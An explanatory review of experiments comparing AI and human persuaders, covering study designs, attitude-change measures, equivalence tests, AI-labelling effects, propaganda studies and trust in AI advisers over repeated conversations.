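# AI and human persuaders compared, and the effect of disclosing the AI

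## How a contest between AI and human persuaders is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an argument for almost any position and defend it in conversation. Since at least late 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how much these arguments change people's minds. Most were run online, and many were about public policy. In these experiments, the persuader is the person or AI trying to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers measure.

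The experiments test whether an AI changes more minds than a human does, and whether it matters if people know that it is an AI. The answers may depend on each other. If an AI is more persuasive only while people take it for a human, a label would remove its advantage. If people are persuaded just as much when they know, a label will do little to weaken the persuasion, though it may still be worth having for other reasons. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

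### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees. Three of them measured political attitudes, and their procedure is typical:

1. The persuadee answers three questions about a policy stance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is the starting attitude.
2. Software assigns the persuadee at random, on the spot, to a text chat. The partner may be an AI that argues for the stance, a human who argues for it, or a chatbot that talks about a neutral subject.
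3. The two sides take turns for between two and ten exchanges. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.
4. The persuadee answers the same three questions again.
5. The researchers compare the final attitudes of the groups, adjusting for where each persuadee started.

The persuasive effect is the difference in outcomes between people who faced a persuader and people who had the neutral chat. Ordinary crowd workers had an effect of 4.7 points, and the AI's effect was 8.2 points larger.

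Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a gap at the end comes from the conversations. People who quit partway can upset this balance. In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and neutral chats than out of the chats with humans. The team therefore recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still ahead.

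Researchers call the neutral chat an active control, because people in that group have a similar experience without any attempt to persuade them. The control matters because people who answer a question twice may change their answer for reasons unrelated to any argument. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled as an AI lost 7.06 points of confidence in the theory, while the control group gained 0.82. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 7.88 points.

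An active control does not remove every distortion, because participants who have just heard the case for a policy can guess which answer the experimenter might like, while those who chatted about a neutral subject cannot. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that part of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later, which is hard to explain by a wish to please the experimenter.

The same design works for static messages, which the persuadee reads but cannot answer. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave their control group a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a variant in which each of 7,996 readers saw five paragraphs, one of them off-topic, and so supplied both persuasion and control scores.

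Asking for people's attitudes beforehand makes the comparison more precise, because people differ on most policies by far more than any message moves them, and a starting score removes most of that variation. The drawback is that people who have just given an answer may stick to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) argued in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that the design introduces no such bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* reports a test of that claim on six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults. Measured effects were consistently but only slightly smaller when people answered twice, and the gain in precision was large enough that the design remains a sound choice. Before-and-after figures may therefore be slightly low, but there is no obvious reason why that should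 favour either the AI or the humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran their experiments single-blind, without telling persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. They did not ask persuadees to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones.

### Points, intervals and equivalence

One percentage point here is one hundredth of the attitude scale, so a persuadee who goes from 40 to 50 has moved 10 points. Published effects are averages, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest did not move.

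Any sample differs somewhat from the wider population, so researchers report a confidence interval around each estimate. The AI's lead over crowd workers was 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 9.7. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the lead.

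An interval that includes zero is easy to misread. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, such a result lacks evidence of a difference but doesn't prove that there is none. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans the same AI-written policy messages with a label naming an AI, a label naming a human expert, or no label. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human one, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. That difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of almost 3 points, which would be about 30% of the messages' average effect of 9.74 points.

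An equivalence test deals with this problem. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points in either direction. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss of more than 3 points, and the other whether they rule out a gain of more than 3 points. If both do, any true difference is probably smaller than 3 points. With the customary 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -3 and +3 points.

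Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this test in a study where a chatbot argued for policies to 1,500 British adults. A prominent AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval fell within the 3.7-point bounds they had set before collecting the data, so the label counted as practically equivalent to no label.

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on its bounds. A change of 3.7 points would be more than a quarter of the 12.6 points by which the unlabelled chatbot moved people, which some readers would not call negligible. The figures from Gallegos and colleagues would pass with bounds of 3 points but fail with bounds of 2.

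### Actual author, stated author and purpose

Studies of AI persuasion often mix up who wrote a message, who the audience believes wrote it, and what the audience knows about its purpose. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) describes the common ways of comparing AI and human sources. Some researchers show AI and human messages without naming the source, some name it truthfully, and others attribute the same message to an AI for some readers and to a human for the rest.

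When a study labels AI and human texts truthfully, the two groups of readers see different words and different labels, so the researcher cannot tell which difference produced the result. A two-by-two design separates the two effects by showing both the AI and the human texts under each label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI text moves readers 10 points and a human text moves them 8 when readers believe a human wrote both. Suppose also that labeling either text as AI-written reduces its effect by 3 points.

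| | Label names a human | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the text | 10 points | 7 points |
| A human wrote the text | 8 points | 5 points |

The AI text leads by 2 points within each column, where both texts carry the same label. Within each row, where the text is the same, the AI label lowers the result by 3 points. An experiment with truthful labels would include only the AI text at 7 and the human text at 8. The human writers would win, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that the AI in this example writes less persuasively. If the label had no effect, the AI text would stay at 10 and keep its lead.

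Labeling the AI puts human persuaders ahead only if the label reduces the AI's persuasive effect by more than its lead. Ballot and colleagues found that people moved 5.9 points less when their chatbot was labeled as an AI than when it was labeled as a human. A reduction of that size would reverse a 2-point lead, but not the 8.2-point lead that the AI had over crowd workers in Hackenburg and colleagues' chats. This comparison is only an illustration, because the 5.9 and 8.2 figures come from different topics and different people.

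*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) used the two-by-two design with stories by ChatGPT and by human authors. Some readers saw correct labels and others saw swapped ones. Readers rated a story poorly when it was labeled as AI-written, even if a person had written it, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

People may not believe the label they see. Gallegos and colleagues found that 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label. Some researchers instead group people by their own guesses about the source, which is riskier because those beliefs aren't randomly assigned. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, a study of replies to therapy scenarios, ChatGPT's replies scored highest when readers thought a therapist wrote them (29.97), and therapists' replies scored lowest when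 readers thought ChatGPT wrote them (22.74). Readers may have attributed replies to ChatGPT because they already disliked them.

People's assumptions about who wrote an unlabelled message also vary widely. In one of Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments, about 94% of the people who read AI messages thought a human had written them. In Gallegos and colleagues' 2024 study, 39% of the readers who saw no label thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 2026 study, which used a live chatbot, 98 to 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, with or without a label. A label can only change the beliefs of people who don't already think they are dealing with an AI, so a null result with an obvious chatbot is weak evidence about the effect of labelling an AI that passes for a person.

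A person may know that their partner is a chatbot without knowing that a campaign has instructed it to argue for one side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr separated the effects of disclosing the chatbot's identity and its purpose by running the same chatbot under three conditions: no disclosure, an AI label, and an AI label together with the chatbot's persuasive instructions. The label alone made no measurable difference, but adding the instructions cut the shift in attitudes roughly in half.

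### Ratings and attitude change

Researchers also measure outcomes other than attitude change. Many ask people how convincing a message seemed or how credible its author was. Others ask what people intend to do, and a few record what people actually do. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, let the people being persuaded give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

These measures can produce different results for the same message. Chang and colleagues had 480 American smokers read anti-smoking messages or an off-topic control text. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, but the researchers attributed some of the anti-smoking messages to an AI and others to human experts. Participants rated the experts as more credible, but the attribution did not affect how risky they thought smoking was or their intentions to quit. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* reports a similar split. People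 judged advisers less competent when they knew the advisers were AI, but they did not rate the advice lower or become less willing to follow it. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) found that disclosing who had written a set of anti-vaping messages changed people's ratings but did not significantly change how they ranked the messages.

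Researchers disagree about how well ratings of persuasiveness can stand in for measured persuasion, a dispute that *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* summarises. Several studies have found that people who rate a message as more persuasive also tend to change their attitudes more. Critics answer that this pattern describes differences between people and may not show which messages are more persuasive. For example, easily impressed readers might rate every message highly and shift their views after each one. Ratings and attitude change would then correlate across readers, even if the message with the higher average rating changed attitudes less. In support of using ratings, a longitudinal study of vaping prevention ads found that the ads people had rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

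The critics' warning seems especially apt for label experiments. A label gives people information about the author, and a credibility rating is largely an opinion about the author, so a label can easily lower the rating even if the argument still persuades. Findings that people dislike or distrust AI text are therefore weak evidence that a label would make it less persuasive. Attitude change is also a limited guide to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated.

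### The human opponent

A claim that AI is more persuasive than humans is hard to interpret without knowing which humans were tested. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI beat crowd workers by 8.2 points. These workers earned £12 an hour, had no notice of the subject, and could win a £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth. The AI's lead was 4.1 points against elite debaters, who had weeks of notice, paid research time, coaching and prizes of up to £1,000. Testing only the crowd workers would have produced a margin twice as large, and part of it would have reflected their lack of preparation and motivation.

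The practical meaning of a win also depends on the opponent. Beating a random crowd worker suggests that an AI could outperform a casual volunteer in a text chat. The AI also beat professional canvassers, which bears on whether a campaign could replace paid staff.

The rules of the contest can also affect the result. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep humans from inserting AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Both rules make the comparison more controlled, but they may have slowed the humans down compared with a campaign worker who can paste in prepared answers. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or family doctor might do better, as might an experienced negotiator or politician.

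## AI-written messages against human-written messages

The simplest way to compare an AI with a human persuader is to have each write a static message of about the same length for the same position. Readers usually don't know who wrote which text, though the results of Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labeling the texts would change little.

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), which predates current models, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI was as persuasive as humans, but it was weaker at changing what people intended to do. The AI in these experiments included chatbots, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to a summary by CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works. The summary also attributes one of the results to people's assumptions about machines, such as that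 they are more accurate and objective than humans. That effect comes from the stated source rather than the writing. The pooled average is therefore weak evidence on whether a language model can write a better argument than a person.

### Early models against propagandists and lay writers

Several experiments between 2021 and 2024 directly compared AI-written messages with human-written ones. They tested models that are now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

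The earliest of these studies, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. The team took six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on that topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics. They also gave their opinions on the other four without reading anything, as a control.

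Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among readers of the original human-written propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's articles, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. These figures are shares of people who agreed, so they aren't comparable with shifts on an attitude scale. The claims were also fairly obscure, and people probably change their minds more easily about obscure claims than about familiar policies. The human-written articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written.

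In late 2022, Bai and colleagues tested messages about familiar policies. One experiment, with 1,203 Americans, concerned a ban on smoking in public places, and another, with 2,016, concerned a ban on assault weapons. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages for the smoking ban and GPT-3.5 wrote 50 for the assault weapons ban. Lay writers who supported the policies wrote the same number, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message.

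On smoking, the AI messages moved readers 3.62 points and the human messages 3.36. On assault weapons, the AI messages moved them 1.81 points and the human messages 2.35. In a third experiment, which had no human writers, GPT-3.5 moved people by an average of 3.15 points on four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

Neither difference between AI and human messages was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. On assault weapons, the 95% interval ran from 1.74 points in favor of the human messages to 0.70 points in favor of the AI messages. The 1.74-point gap would be about three quarters of the human messages' effect.

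Readers thought the AI messages came from writers who were better informed, more logical and less angry, and that the human messages came from writers more inclined to tell stories. The human writers used "I" more often. Bai and colleagues suggest that AI arguments might suit audiences who value evidence, while human ones might do better in personal settings, but they did not test this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own comparison in April 2024, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It chose 28 less polarised subjects, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Lay writers and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The human arguments raised support the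 most, but their lead over those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was small and not statistically significant.

Anthropic's method may have understated how persuasive its models could be, because it averaged each model's results over four prompts that were not equally effective. The most persuasive prompt allowed the model to make up facts and sources, and a campaign willing to lie could use that prompt every time.

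As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their answers. Few people would change their minds about such facts, so the control doesn't measure how much answers drift when someone rates an ordinary policy claim twice. But any drift would affect the AI and human scores alike, so the comparison between them is still valid.

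Within each class of Claude model, newer generations scored higher than older ones. A much larger experiment suggests that such gains were diminishing. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and surveyed 25,982 people in April and May 2024. Messages from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. No model, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than those by human researchers.

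Persuasion rose with the logarithm of a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values it learns in training). Each doubling added about 0.9 points, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters increased persuasion as much as going from 150 to 300 billion.

Even this gain seemed to come from basic competence. Smaller models more often wrote incoherently or strayed from the subject, and once the team adjusted for this, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The best models already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time, so the team expected larger models to be little more persuasive in short messages. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance or trained any of the models to persuade, so the true limit on persuasion could be higher.

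### GPT-4 against political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. The messages argued for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each read one message on every issue, except for a control group that read none.

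GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. All of the consultants were Democrats, however, and GPT-4's lead came almost entirely from right-leaning messages:

| Issue | GPT-4's lead on the right-leaning side | GPT-4's lead on the left-leaning side |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates | 6.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Rigged elections | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
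| Deportations | 3.4 points | −0.1 points |

The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so there is no obvious sign that the consultants made less effort. They may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. The left-leaning messages are the better test of professional skill, and none of the differences for those messages was significant.

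The task may not have suited the consultants either. They often work in teams over weeks or months, and they may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than arguments of about ten sentences. The experiment used only three consultant messages for each side of an issue, so a single weak text could have noticeably lowered an average. GPT-4 could match these consultants in their own field, but the experiment doesn't show that it could beat a well-prepared campaign team.

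The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 would persuade better by posing as a fellow partisan. They had it write some messages in the language of a Democrat or a Republican, without naming the party. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did 1.2 points better than ordinary GPT-4 messages when arguing for a statement and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one, but neither difference was significant.

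Voice did matter in some cases. A message claiming that elections are rigged was 4.3 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party than in the other party's. One possible reason for the weak overall result is poor imitation, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

Readers could not tell GPT-4's writing from the consultants'. They attributed the AI messages to an AI about 22% of the time, while people who had read only human messages attributed those to an AI 25% of the time.

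### Newer models

Two experiments published in 2026 used stronger models, although those models were from 2025 and newer ones have since surpassed them. In both experiments, the AI-written messages were slightly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

The larger one is the final experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. British writers listed their reasons for a political opinion and wrote a paragraph explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the same reasons, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their view. In the project's main study, writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time. In June 2026, 7,996 new readers saw a selection of both kinds of paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the writers' own.

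The gain depended on how much the AI had changed the impression a paragraph made, which the researchers call distortion. Earlier readers had rated every paragraph on 20 numerical scales, such as how clear and informative it was and how confident its author seemed. The distortion score was the average gap between the ratings of the two versions. The researchers picked the 200 pairs with the lowest scores and the 200 with the highest. The AI version had no significant advantage in the low-distortion pairs, but it was 2.87 points more persuasive in the high-distortion pairs.

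The distortion score doesn't by itself show that AI text persuades by misrepresenting what writers think, because it also counts changes in how informative their paragraphs seem. AI help did misrepresent writers somewhat, making their opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, but it made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative.

The AI also altered impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion group probably contained many poor human paragraphs, which any competent rewrite would beat. Because the researchers did not assign distortion at random, the experiment can't separate the effect of distorting a view from the effect of improving bad writing.

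The overall lead of 1.41 points should also be treated with caution because it averages the two extremes and leaves out the pairs in between. The writers were asked to explain their opinions and were offered no prize for changing anyone's mind.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of attitudes, and some writers were offered a prize. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote social media posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer research charities. Each reader saw three AI posts and three human posts on one page, without knowing which was which. Readers could then keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

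In the first experiment, with 658 Americans, the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2% of a reader's bonus, and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second experiment, with 642 Americans, the human writers were 164 members of the public who competed for $10 bonuses. The average AI post received 13.3% of a reader's bonus, and the average human post received 10.5%.

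Both differences were statistically significant but small, and readers had only ten cents at stake. Because the posts competed for the same money, the results can't show whether AI appeals would raise total donations. They may only show which post people favour when they see several together. Neither of the 2026 experiments included professional writers, so it remains unclear whether newer models would beat consultants in this format.

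### What a single message denies the AI

In Hackenburg and colleagues' live chats, the AI's lead over crowd workers was 8.2 points, compared with 1.41 points in the writing assistance experiment. One likely reason is that a single message gives an AI little opportunity to use its strengths.

A writer has to guess what readers will object to, whereas an AI in a conversation can answer objections as the reader raises them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, separates static messages from conversations for this reason. Anthropic also listed the lack of back-and-forth as a limitation of its own study.

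Knowing a reader's background is a poor substitute for hearing why they are reluctant to give. Caffier and colleagues tailored some posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, the tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, but tailoring did not help the AI significantly more than it helped the human writers.

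Some evidence counts against this explanation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared generic AI messages with customised ones and with interactive exchanges on controversial American issues. Neither customisation nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The 1.41 and 8.2 point results also involved different topics, models and human opponents, so the gap between them cannot all be attributed to conversation.

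A single message also limits how much an AI can write. Most of these experiments kept the AI and human texts to a similar length, which makes the comparison of writing fair but prevents the AI from offering many more facts and arguments than a person would. In live chat an AI can produce a long answer within seconds, and Hackenburg and colleagues had to add a separate condition to hold it to human length and speed. Speed gives the AI no advantage when readers compare finished texts, because the human writers can look things up and revise, and readers never see how long they took.

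Outside an experiment, an AI can also produce far more messages than a person can. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, and the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

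Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine that a propaganda site had published before or after it started using AI. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's output more than doubled after the change, though something other than AI may have contributed. AI text that is only as persuasive as human text could still be valuable to a propagandist who can publish that much more of it.

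With many drafts, a person can also discard the bad ones. Two of the 18 articles that GPT-3 wrote for Goldstein and colleagues never made the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose from 43.5% to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the 47.4% for the original propaganda. When the researchers also improved the prompts and counted only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals.

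That last figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, while an editor would have to choose before seeing any results. Bai and colleagues tested this kind of advance selection by having 300 people each pick the most promising of five AI messages. The chosen messages were 0.94 points more persuasive than AI messages picked at random, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so the benefit of human selection was small and uncertain.

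## AI against ordinary people in conversation

Several teams have tested AI in live chat against people with no special training in persuasion. The AI was usually more persuasive, but its advantage depended on the model, the task and how reliable its earlier advice had been.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans online between December 2023 and April 2024 and ran 600 short debates. Participants first filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Software then paired each of them at random with another participant or with GPT-4, and picked one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each debate had five steps:

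1. The participant rates their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.
2. Software gives the participant one side at random and the opponent the other. Both have four minutes to set out their case.
3. Both have three minutes to answer the other side's arguments.
4. Both have three minutes for a conclusion.
5. The participant rates their agreement again.

In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these answers to find arguments that would convince that particular person.

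Unlike the people being persuaded in Hackenburg and colleagues' chats, these participants had to argue for a side, which may have affected their views. In every condition except GPT-4 with survey data, they tended to move towards the side they had argued for. A strong opponent may therefore have succeeded partly by stopping people from convincing themselves. The experiment had no control group that skipped the debate, so its results show which opponents were more persuasive, but not how far each one moved people.

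GPT-4 with survey data did best. The odds of a participant ending up in closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans without such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of its opposite. The study's best-known figure, 64.4%, restates this result as a probability, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to 1.812 divided by 2.812.

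The figure compares two people with the same starting view, one who debated GPT-4 with survey data and one who debated a human. If one of them ended up agreeing more with their opponent than the other did, it would be the person who faced GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Two equally good persuaders would score 50%. The figure leaves out ties, where both people ended up agreeing equally with their opponents, which are probably common on a five-point scale. It does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of the people it debated. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that people who faced GPT-4 with survey data moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent on that scale than people who faced a human.

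The 64.4% also applies only to GPT-4 with survey data. Without the data, its odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, which corresponds to about 55%. The interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. Human debaters did not benefit significantly from seeing the data.

The article originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without, but that result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed the P-value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the customary 0.05 threshold. They estimate that the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The data may well have helped, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

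GPT-4 faced fairly weak opposition. The human debaters were paid about $3, could debate only once and had a few minutes to think of arguments on a subject they had not chosen. Some had to defend a position they disagreed with, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because GPT-4 with survey data kept its advantage when the researchers counted only human opponents who believed in the side they argued. GPT-4 also had a handicap, since it was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more.

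### Persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for results, since a flat fee gives people little reason to argue well. The first version, from May 2025, had Philipp Schoenegger as lead author and a title that simply called language models more persuasive than incentivised humans. The 2026 revision covers two models and reaches a more qualified conclusion.

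In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with one of 354 human persuaders or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly told the persuader to push the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker picked the answer they were pushing. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

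Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer without advice, so a comparison with people who worked alone is a better measure of persuasion. Those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right.

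| Persuader | Change in accuracy when pushing the right answer | Change in accuracy when pushing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Paid human | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

Claude's effect on quiz takers was roughly one and a half times that of human persuaders when it told the truth and nearly twice as large when it misled people. This doesn't necessarily mean Claude is better at deceiving than at informing because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who already get 70% of the answers right have much more room to get worse than to improve. Quiz takers picked the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did, so they resisted both more often than not.

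A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, and produced a weaker result. It had no human persuaders, so the team compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the trivia and illusion questions used in both. DeepSeek was ahead when pushing wrong answers. Participants picked those answers 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 28.2% of the time with human persuaders. When the persuaders pushed right answers, participants picked them 91.9% of the time with DeepSeek and 89.8% with humans, a difference that was not significant. The difference across both kinds of advice was not significant either.

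DeepSeek could still be slightly better than humans at truthful persuasion. People followed truthful human advice about 90% of the time, so no persuader could have beaten the humans by much. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to a DeepSeek or human persuader, because the two were tested in separate experiments.

The bonus made the human persuaders more motivated, but it couldn't give them knowledge they lacked. They also wrote less, an average of 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70.

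### Trust over repeated conversations

Many persuasion experiments measure only a first meeting, but people often return to the same chatbot. Claude's lead in the quiz started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and was nearly gone by the end. Human persuaders were as effective on the last question as on the first.

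The AI models became less persuasive mainly on questions where they argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had firmly rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a wrong answer from a human made almost no difference. This pattern suggests that people were learning to distrust the AI, but Liu and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, and people who reject wrong answers may be more sceptical to begin with.

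*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by controlling how often an adviser was right. Participants first answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers chose which answer the adviser argued for, so they could give the adviser a good or bad record over the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

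In one experiment, 203 students talked to an AI that, at the end, argued against a correct answer they were very sure of. Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to an AI that had been right four times, but only 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Among students who never saw the correct answers, 38% gave in to the AI that had been right and 48% to the one that had been wrong, and the difference was not significant. These students trusted an AI that had misled them every time no less than one that had been right every time.

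That finding makes the fading lead in the quiz less reassuring. Nobody reveals the correct answer after a conversation about immigration or taxes, so a persuader on such topics could keep people's trust for much longer.

The project's fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants as advisers. The 263 people who received advice all saw the correct answers afterwards. The researchers did not tell them whether their adviser was a human or an AI, although nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% with a human.

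Those two figures understate GPT-5's advantage because they include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the person already believed. When the adviser disagreed with the person in their first conversation, GPT-5 won them over 83% of the time and humans did so 50% of the time.

The adviser's record then made a large difference for GPT-5 and little for humans. The table shows how often people gave in during the fifth conversation:

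| Adviser | Right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two of the four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

GPT-5 led by 39 points after a perfect record but by 10 after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting an AI and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. It's less clear that a good record raises trust above its starting level. The increase from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the fifth was not significant, though an additional analysis that accounted for whether the adviser was telling the truth found some gain.

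Assignment in this experiment was not entirely random. When the software could not find a human partner for a participant within three minutes, it moved the participant to GPT-5. These participants made up nearly half of the GPT-5 group. GPT-5 was still significantly more persuasive when the researchers excluded them.

A good record did little for human advisers, and Jones and colleagues suggest this is because many could not explain a correct answer convincingly even when the researchers gave it to them. When arguing for the truth, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations and GPT-5 did so in about 5%. One human adviser wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Knowledge helps with physics puzzles, so part of GPT-5's lead probably comes from its better knowledge of the subject, and the lead might be smaller on questions of taste or values.

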